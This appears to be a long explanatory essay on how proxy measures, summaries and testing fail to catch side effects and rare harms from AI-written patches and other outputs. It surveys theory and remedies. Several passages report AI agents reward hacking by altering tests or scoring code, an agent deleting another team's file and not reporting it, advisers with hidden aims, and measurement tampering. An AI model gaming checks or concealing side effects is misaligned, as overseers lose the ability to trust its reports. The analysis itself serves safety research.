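Suppose one strategy for 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors picks each move at random, and another repeats rock, paper, scissors in order. The known opponents are one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. Both strategies average 0.5 per round against each of them, so their rows in the table are identical and the residual spread is zero. But the repeating strategy scores almost nothing against a new opponent who notices the pattern and plays the move that beats the next one, while the random strategy still averages 0.5.

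*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) tests strategies written by language models against 43 hand-coded programs from rock-paper-scissors competitions. These include the competition winners Iocaine and Greenberg, which ran many predictors of the other player's next move and used whichever was working best. They make the set of opponents much more demanding, but a strategy's worst result against the 43 programs still only approximates its true worst case.

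The error is always in the same direction, because adding opponents can lower a strategy's worst result but never raise it. A strategy may therefore look safe only because nobody has written the program that beats it. Searching for such a program, as Rahmani and colleagues had their models do, is a better test than adding more games against familiar opponents. The guaranteed payoff is exact if the game is small enough to search every possible opponent, but in a large game a search may miss a program that beats the strategy because the searcher isn't good enough.

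## What happens to side effects that the summary leaves out?

Leaving something out of a summary matters much more when people use the summary to choose between options. Suppose the summary of each patch gives its speed but not its memory use. A maintainer who picks a patch at random can expect average memory use, but one who picks the fastest of 10,000 may get a patch whose memory use is far from average.

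Suppose speed and memory efficiency, each measured in standard deviations from the average, jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with correlation ρ. The fastest of 10,000 patches is on average about 3.85 standard deviations faster than a typical one, so its expected memory efficiency is 3.85ρ. If ρ is 0, a maintainer who picks the fastest patch can expect average memory use and has only missed a chance to improve it. If ρ is −0.5, perhaps because faster programs keep more data in memory, the chosen patch's expected memory efficiency is about 1.9 standard deviations below average.

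Whether this outweighs the gain in speed depends on how much the maintainer values memory economy. If it matters w times as much as speed, the total gain over a random patch is 3.85(1 + wρ). With ρ = −0.5, this is 1.9 when w is 1, and −1.9 when w is 3. In the second case the maintainer would do better to choose a patch at random. Searching more patches increases the loss, which is only about 0.8 when the maintainer picks the fastest of ten.

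### Optimising an incomplete goal

An AI system that designs its own outputs can go further than the best patch in an existing pool. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that keeps changing the world to raise a **proxy**, a measured quantity that it optimises in place of what a person cares about. The model has four parts:

- The world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible value.
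- The person's utility increases strictly with every attribute.
- A constraint limits which combinations are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so the attributes compete.
- The proxy increases strictly with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

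Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, and here no value can fall below 0. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system raises these two together and uses all available resources, it passes through these states:

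| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 6.78 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy and reaches 20, the highest possible value. The losses come late. Between the last two rows, utility falls by 3.4 while the proxy improves by only 4%. One more unit of revenue reduces diversity by about 0.3 units at the start and by 3.4 units in the fourth row, and the reduction keeps growing from there.

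The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which it has no limit, which requires the set of possible states worth at least u to be compact for every utility level u. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

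Diminishing returns can produce this result. Suppose two attributes must add up to at most 0, and a value of s in either one is worth 1 − 2^(−s). Raising one from 0 to 10 gains almost 1, while lowering the other from 0 to −10 loses 1,023. Moving them to 20 and −20 instead loses over a million. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, like the one for patches, the loss can't exceed 1, but it could still mean the worst possible outcome.

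### When is an omission harmless?

The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for resources, but many don't. Clear variable names don't slow code down, so a search for fast patches doesn't make the names more or less clear. Some omitted attributes improve along with the summary, as memory economy does when ρ is positive.

An omission can also be harmless if something else protects the attribute. If a rule keeps diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the website ends at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a utility of 19.7. Any floor above 2 leaves the designers better off than at the start. Laws and automatic checks often provide such floors, but only for attributes that somebody has already thought of.

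The assumption that attributes are strictly valued matters for both the person and the proxy. If the person stops caring about diversity above 3, a fall from 6.78 to 3 doesn't lower their utility. If the proxy stops rising once revenue and engagement reach 6, there is no incentive to raise them further. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) sets such a threshold for each proxy, to make explicit when a requirement is satisfied. But a threshold doesn't protect the other attributes. The states (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) and (6, 6, 0, 0) both meet a threshold of 6, but their utilities are 19.5 and 12.

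Finally, the theorem assumes that the system optimises the proxy as far as possible. A minister choosing among ten drafts optimises it far less than that. But *Alignment via Generalization* points out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, so the assumption becomes more realistic as AI systems improve.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy combines the number of outages with the results of simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will hardly ever write a change that anyone accepts. Only a very capable agent could cause a catastrophe. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy for outcomes tends to cause one unless the designer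 supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

### Proxies that are nearly right

A proxy can also fail without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three settings but assigns 1 to the crash, so it chooses the crash. Even with 20 switches, which have about a million possible settings, one wrong value is enough to cause this failure.

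They prove a similar but more general result for continuous worlds. Some valuation within the designers' error limits leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state, however small an error the designers tolerate and however rarely they allow a larger one. This valuation can match human values almost everywhere and overrate only a narrow patch around that state.

These results show that such valuations exist, but not how often training would produce one, so the theorem is not a forecast of catastrophe. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural valuations that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

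A proxy can also cause side effects when it increases with every attribute people care about but weights them differently than people do. A restaurant system whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still spend its whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible. In the website example, optimising a proxy that gives revenue 100 times the weight of each other attribute leads to about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Utility is then 10.3, which is lower than when the proxy ignored two attributes. Reporting the four attributes separately avoids this problem because the designers can apply their own weights.

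### What a calibrated adviser can still choose

Suppose an AI adviser predicts, with perfect calibration, each patch's chance of passing the tests and its running time. If a hundred patches share the best pair of values, the summary gives the maintainer no way to choose among them, so the maintainer accepts whichever the adviser proposes.

These patches may differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to maintain. Suppose their expected utilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8. A patch chosen at random would be worth 0.65 on average. An adviser with the same aims as the maintainer would propose a patch worth nearly 0.8, and one with opposite aims would propose a patch worth little more than 0.5. The maintainer can therefore lose up to 0.3, the residual spread, even though every prediction is correct.

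Even an adviser that isn't hostile might have picked up an unwanted tendency in training, such as writing code that depends on its maker's paid services. A larger search gives it more patches with the same summary to choose from, so the tendency can have more effect. The worst of ten such patches is worth about 0.53 on average, and the worst of 100 is worth about 0.503.

The maintainer could ask for every patch with the best values and draw one at random. This gives 0.65 if the list is complete, but the adviser may have left out the good patches.

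Discounting the adviser's predictions doesn't help either. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever report does the most damage. Under the best cautious rule, the decision-maker takes reports within a "trust region" at face value and treats any other report as the closest belief inside the region. For a yes-or-no question, the region is an interval around the decision-maker's prior probability, and it shrinks to the prior itself if the adviser is truthful less than half the time. This rule limits the damage from false reports, but the adviser with 100 equally rated patches makes only true reports, and any discount applies equally to all 100 patches.

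### Measurements that stay good for the wrong reason

Suppose a maintainer wants the patch with the fewest predicted entries in next month's error log. One patch repairs the fault, and another stops the program from writing to the log. The forecast for each is zero entries, and both forecasts are correct.

Here the summary does include a measurement of the fault, but the second patch breaks the link between the measurement and the fault, so more accurate forecasts of the log can't distinguish the patches. The AI system may still have worked out that the second patch leaves the fault in place. If so, it would help to have the system report this.

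Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem **eliciting latent knowledge** in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people judge its plans by predicted camera footage. A thief could take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. People could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The training data therefore don't determine which of the two the system becomes.

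Several independent measurements make deception harder. For example, if a fault remains, users will keep complaining even though the log is empty. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of text examples to test whether a method can tell real success from **measurement tampering**, where every measurement looks good but the outcome didn't happen. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but missed some tampering.

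Coding agents sometimes alter the measurements used to judge them, so a completed task may show only that the model exploited the task or its environment. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the answer used to check their work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could also skip verification steps or infer answers from nearby metadata.

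How often agents cheat varies greatly between models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

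These rates cover ordinary side effects as well as tampering. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. If the summary gave only the space freed, the deletion would look like a success.

Selecting the best of several attempts can turn a low rate of cheating into a high one. Suppose each attempt cheats independently and cheating always gets the top score. At a rate of 0.8%, a maintainer who takes the best of ten attempts selects a cheating one 8% of the time, or 55% of the time with 100 attempts. At 4.1%, the figures are 34% and 98%. Many ordinary tasks offer fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios, but Gray Swan argues that agents encounter them many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

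### Random audits

The maintainer can check for omitted effects by comparing outputs that have the same summary:

1. After the adviser has made its proposals, choose some cases at random.
2. In each case, take the proposed patch and a random patch from the same same-summary set.
3. Ask reviewers to examine both closely, without telling them which is which.
4. Compare their average ratings.

Suppose the adviser always proposes patches worth about 0.5 when a random one would be worth 0.65, and the reviewers' ratings have a standard error of 0.2. About 30 pairs are then enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Detecting a loss of 0.03 would take roughly 800 pairs.

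Comparing two random patches from the same set also shows how much the summary leaves out on average. The comparison can't establish the residual spread, which is a maximum. That maximum matters because an adviser with its own aims will look for the extremes. Detecting very rare harms requires much larger audits.

The reviewers also need evidence that the adviser can't alter. They would learn nothing from rereading the same empty error log, but disabling a component exposed the unused libraries in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Some effects appear only after adoption, so the maintainer would have to merge some of the randomly chosen patches and follow them for months. A government can hardly enact randomly chosen laws to see what happens, but it could ask independent lawyers to compare two drafts that have the same forecasts.

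### Changing the summary over time

When an audit finds an omitted effect, the designers can add it to the summary. If the summary must stay short, they can instead change what it contains as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose including the attributes with the highest **sensitivity**, meaning those where spending a little more of the shared resource adds the most utility.

On the website, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the system. Under their method, each small step up to that point increases utility.

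This guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute no further than the gain in the proxy requires. Otherwise it might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without this assumption, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. The designers must also review the system often enough for the speed at which it changes things, and know how much every attribute currently matters, including those outside the proxy.

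### Penalising side effects

If the system could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. But on the website, holding them constant would prevent all improvement, because diversity and well-being already use nearly all the resources. Revenue and engagement can't rise together unless diversity or well-being falls.

Combining this restriction with a changing proxy works better. The designers could first let the system trade revenue against diversity while holding the other two fixed, which takes both to 5. They could then do the same with engagement and well-being, reaching the optimum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the optimum whenever utility and the constraint have suitable shapes.

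An attribute that nobody has thought of is hard to hold constant. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because no later action can restore it. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalising changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. In a simulated world based on the Game of Life, applying this penalty to a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

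A penalty for side effects needs a carefully chosen baseline. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the result with never having acted, the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken without its help. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

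A penalty on irreversible changes would have discouraged the agent from deleting the other team's file. It would do less to prevent a patch that makes every page load slightly slower, since a later patch can undo the slowdown. Nobody can calculate which futures a law makes harder to reach. Somebody also has to set the size of the penalty, because the side effects remain if it is too small and the system does nothing if it is too large.

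### Selecting less hard

Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, but the right amount is hard to find. On the website, it is best to stop when the proxy reaches 10, about 71% of its maximum, but a designer who sees only revenue and engagement cannot work that out.

Cross and colleagues suggest using quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary outputs instead of taking the best one. This makes each output at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the average amount of any kind of harm is also at most 1/q times what it was.

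The earlier score overrates one worthless patch in 10,000. With that score, picking at random from the top 100 of 10,000 patches yields about 0.69 on average, compared with 0.26 for picking the top scorer, because the worthless patch is only one of the hundred.

Choosing at random from the top fraction q works less well against common side effects. With q at 1%, harm is limited only to 100 times its ordinary level, which is no help if ordinary patches already do noticeable harm. In the speed and memory example, a random patch from the fastest 1% is on average 2.67 standard deviations faster than a typical one. If ρ is −0.5 and memory matters three times as much as speed, the maintainer still loses 1.3 compared with choosing at random from all the patches.

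## What happens to rare consequences?

A reviewer who compares a few dozen patches can notice a side effect that many of them share, but not a disaster that happens once in 100,000 uses. The guarantees in earlier sections don't help much either, because they allow a small error on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the worst outcome of a patch to payment software is the destruction of every customer's records, which is 1,000,000 units worse than the best outcome. If a scale from 0 to 1 covers both outcomes, a permitted error of 0.01 is 10,000 units. A patch that destroys the records once in 100,000 uses loses 10 units of expected value per use, a thousandth of the permitted error. A summary can therefore meet its stated accuracy and still give this patch the same value as a harmless one.

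Those 10 units can still determine whether the patch is worth adopting. If the patch otherwise saves 5 units per use, adopting it causes a net loss of 5 units per use on average. Over 100,000 uses, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Reducing the permitted error to 1 unit means setting ε to 0.000001. When the data needed grows as 1/ε², this takes 100 million times as much.

The exact expected utility includes the 10 units (or more, for someone risk-averse), so the difficulty is in estimating it. A maintainer who averages the results of 1,000 past uses will not see the harm 99% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases it appears once, and the average loss is 1,000 units per use, 100 times too high.

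### How many clean trials are enough?

If a harm has probability p in each use, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is larger. By this **rule of three**, n trials without the harm give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p.

If 1,000 trials produce no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of harm is about 0.3% per use. For a harm of 1 million units, that bound still allows an expected loss of 3,000 units per use. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without harm.

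A patch has to be much safer than the bound to pass such a test reliably. A patch that causes the harm once in 200,000 uses satisfies the bound but fails the test 78% of the time. Passing is also weaker evidence of safety when a patch is chosen from many because it passed. If an AI system writes 10,000 patches that each cause the harm once in 100,000 uses, about 500 of them will pass.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem, as in the assessment of a computer system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The utility company offered to show that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that 99% confidence in this rate requires 4,603 demands without a failure. They then ask how much testing to require if the system fails and engineers repair the fault.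 Repeating the original test isn't strict enough, because even a poor system will eventually pass with enough attempts.

Their solution counts the earlier failure as evidence about the software. If all failure probabilities are considered equally likely before testing, a system that fails on the 1,000th demand must pass 5,635 more demands after it is repaired. A failure on the first demand raises this to 6,634. The rule assumes that the repair introduces no new fault, which is a strong assumption when an AI agent rewrites large parts of a program after each failure.

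Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating 99% confidence as near-certainty. Being 99% confident that a failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher. If the higher rate were 1 in 10, that 1% chance would add 1 in 1,000 to the overall chance of failure, as much as the bound itself.

### Software that must almost never fail

Running enough trials becomes impractical when each one takes a long time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait for a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years.

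Requirements like this have a practical basis. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one over 30 years. They also show that, for an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, t hours without failure give only a 50% chance of another t hours without failure. Anyone who claims far more than this must already have strong reasons to trust the software.

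A record of past repairs doesn't remove the need for impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions as programmers removed faults. Extending this trend to the required reliability would mean removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

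Another idea is to write several versions of a program and let them vote. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. The chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

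Versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on one in 10,000 of those and on no others. Each version then fails once in a million inputs overall, but two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were unrelated. Versions written by the same AI model might also share its misunderstandings.

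These results apply less to small programs that run quickly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports a test system that ran and checked 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, 300,000 trials take about 16 minutes on one core. Some programs have so few possible inputs that a modest computer can test them all within a day. Butler and Finelli accept that testing is feasible for a system that handles one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

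Ashmore's figures depend on automatically checking whether each answer is right. If a patch causes harm only after months of use, each trial takes months, and nobody can try out a draft law 300,000 times.

### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the patch fails once in 100,000 tests, always on one kind of payment that makes up 1 in 1,000 test cases. It then fails on 1% of those payments. If they later grow to a tenth of all payments, the patch will fail once in 1,000 uses, at an expected cost of 1,000 units per use.

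Littlewood and Strigini note that representative testing is possible in some industrial settings, but the same program can be much more reliable for one user than another. They know of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. An attacker can make the difference extreme by sending only the inputs that cause the harm.

### Evidence that there are no faults

A program with no faults never fails, however long it runs. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, use this fact to replace a failure rate with the probability that the program is free of faults. If this probability is q, and a faulty version fails with probability r in each use, the chance of T uses without failure is

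q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ᵀ.

The chance that software never fails is always at least q, the chance that it has no faults. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in total. Even if the chance of failure on each trip is one in a billion, there is only a 5% chance that no trip triggers a failure. But if there is a 90% chance that the software has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that no trip triggers a failure.

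Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim can be plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a particular kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. Estimating q requires records of how many similar programs were fault-free, and they say nobody was collecting suitable ones. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 95% after 18 successes.

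Ordinary testing is still useful in case the program does have a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail, and one realistic test would have revealed a problem. We can also combine test results with the probability that a fault exists. If there is a 1% chance that the payment patch has the fault, and tests show that a faulty version would destroy the records at most once in 1,000 uses, the expected loss is at most 10 units per use.

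### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Sometimes there are warning signs before the first failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for them by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a particular harmful behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Their method extends the pattern among the riskiest queries to much larger numbers:

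1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each of, say, 1,000 queries.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability to the score −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such high scores are.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability among, say, 100,000 queries.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of about 10^(−2.7), or 1 in 460, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and repeating the step gives about 1 in 60 for 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest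 values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of settings, their forecast for the riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method requires test queries like those in actual use, and Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt. It is also sensitive to which queries are in the test set, because it uses only ten of them. A software project could use the same approach to estimate how often a coding agent deletes needed files on each of 1,000 tasks, then forecast the worst case in 100,000 tasks.

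*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case. It randomly splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for actual use. This training makes failures easier to forecast, but not necessarily less frequent or less severe.

### Estimating tiny probabilities

Testers can also make the harm more common in their trials and then correct for this. Suppose a tester chooses inputs so that each one that causes the one-in-100,000 harm appears 10,000 times as often as in ordinary use. If 100 of 1,000 trials then fail, dividing that rate by 10,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The 1,000 trials give a fairly precise estimate, but only if the tester can find such inputs and knows how common they are in ordinary use.

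Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) tested this approach on small language models. They estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token even once. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times for each type of input.

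Their second approach, which doesn't need to find a single failure, splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes that the two parts vary independently. Both approaches gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs that produce the token did best. Wu and Hilton point out that the search can be hopeless for some programs, such as one that scrambles its input like a cryptographic code, even when the probability of a given output is easy to calculate.

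The usual measures of accuracy also hide errors in tiny probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, a forecast of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and Hilton therefore use p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. The best possible score is zero. An estimate 100 times too low scores about 94, and one 100 times too high scores about 3.6.

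That measure is infinite when the estimate is zero, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The paper proposes a measure that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. It also introduces an estimation method that breaks a rare event into more common steps, much as five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100,000. This method was often the most accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models, so these results may not carry over to larger ones.

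Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete answers from larger models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers sampled from an altered version of the model that was more likely to answer harmfully, then reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful answers would only show that the probability is below about 0.6%.

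Rewording a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. The method also requires access to the model's internal weights and relies on another AI system to judge which answers are harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not the altered one. It repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

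### Releasing in stages

A maintainer who can't rule out a harm in advance can release the patch to a few users first. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after t clean uses the chance that the next s are also clean is t/(t + s), again for an observer with no other knowledge. A stage that adds 10% to the total number of uses therefore has about a 91% chance of being clean. Growing from 1,000 uses to a million takes 73 such stages, and the chance that all of them are clean is about 0.1%, the same as if the patch were released to everyone at once.

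Releasing a patch in stages limits how many failures happen before anyone can react, but it does not make a first failure less likely. If the patch fails once in 10,000 uses, releasing it for a million uses at once causes about 100 failures. If each stage instead adds 10% to the uses so far, the first failure typically comes after roughly 10,000 uses, in a stage of about 1,000, so that stage usually has only one failure.

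A staged release works if failures show up before the next stage begins and a single failure is bearable. If one failure destroys every customer's records, stopping the release afterwards is too late. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of harm seen during use and forecasting how much longer the release can safely continue, which could give a warning before the first failure.

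Littlewood and Strigini discuss building trust through a series of small improvements, each with a long record of use. They warn that in some large systems, another repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. If an AI system replaces the code every day, the record also restarts every day, because the earlier failure-free use was of a different version.

### Limiting the loss

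Some precautions reduce the size of a loss instead of its probability. For example, if the maintainer keeps a copy of the customer records where the payment software can't reach it, the worst loss might fall from 1,000,000 units to 1,000. An expected loss of 10 units per use then allows a failure rate of 1 in 100, and establishing that bound takes 300 trials without a failure instead of 300,000. An error of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale then amounts to only 10 units.

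The limit has to be reliable too. If the patch fails once in 100 uses, and restoring the copy fails in one of every 1,000 such cases, the full loss happens once in 100,000 uses. This adds about 10 units to the average loss per use.

Engineers have long used this approach for nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. In Littlewood and Wright's example, a target of one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable for a reactor's software largely because the reactor had a simple backup system that used no software. If the backup also failed once in 1,000 demands, independently of the software, both would fail together once in a million. Showing that rate directly for software alone, with 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure.

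Limits can also reduce the benefits. A daily cap on payments might stop a faulty patch from emptying an account, but it would also block some legitimate purchases. An expiry date on a law limits how long the law can cause harm, but it can't undo harm already done.

### Harms that nobody has named

If the maintainer knows that a patch might destroy customer records, the forecaster can add the probability of that loss to the summary. The maintainer then multiplies the probability by 1,000,000, the size of the loss in units, and subtracts the result from the value the patch would have without the harm. The probability needs its own standard of accuracy, though, because an error of one in a million changes the expected loss by 1 unit, while an error of 0.01 changes it by 10,000.

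The summary leaves out any harm that nobody has named, and the testing methods can't add it because each needs some way to recognise the harm, such as a formal property of the output or an AI judge instructed to look for it. For example, if the tests check only payments and customer records, the patch could pass all 300,000 trials even though it occasionally copies card numbers into a public log.

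Littlewood and Strigini describe a partial solution from the design of fault-tolerant systems. Designers assume that only certain kinds of failure can happen, estimate the probability that this assumption holds, and count every case in which it doesn't as a failure. A maintainer could similarly add to the list the probability of any serious harm not already on it.

The probability that a patch causes an unlisted harm is hard to estimate and hard to use. If none of the last 1,000 patches caused one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per patch. With a possible loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected loss could be as high as 3,000 units per patch, which may be more than most patches are worth. The maintainer may be more careful because of this figure, but can't use it to choose among patches, since it is the same for all of them. It may also be wrong for a new AI system whose patches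 differ from past ones.

Searching for unusual behaviour may reveal some harms that nobody had named. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. A maintainer could look at extreme values of a broad measure, such as the amount of data a program writes, and might find the card numbers in the log.

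Some limits on loss work even when nobody has identified the harm in advance. A program without network access can't send customer records over the network, whatever fault it has. It could still charge customers the wrong amount, and preventing that would take a different limit.
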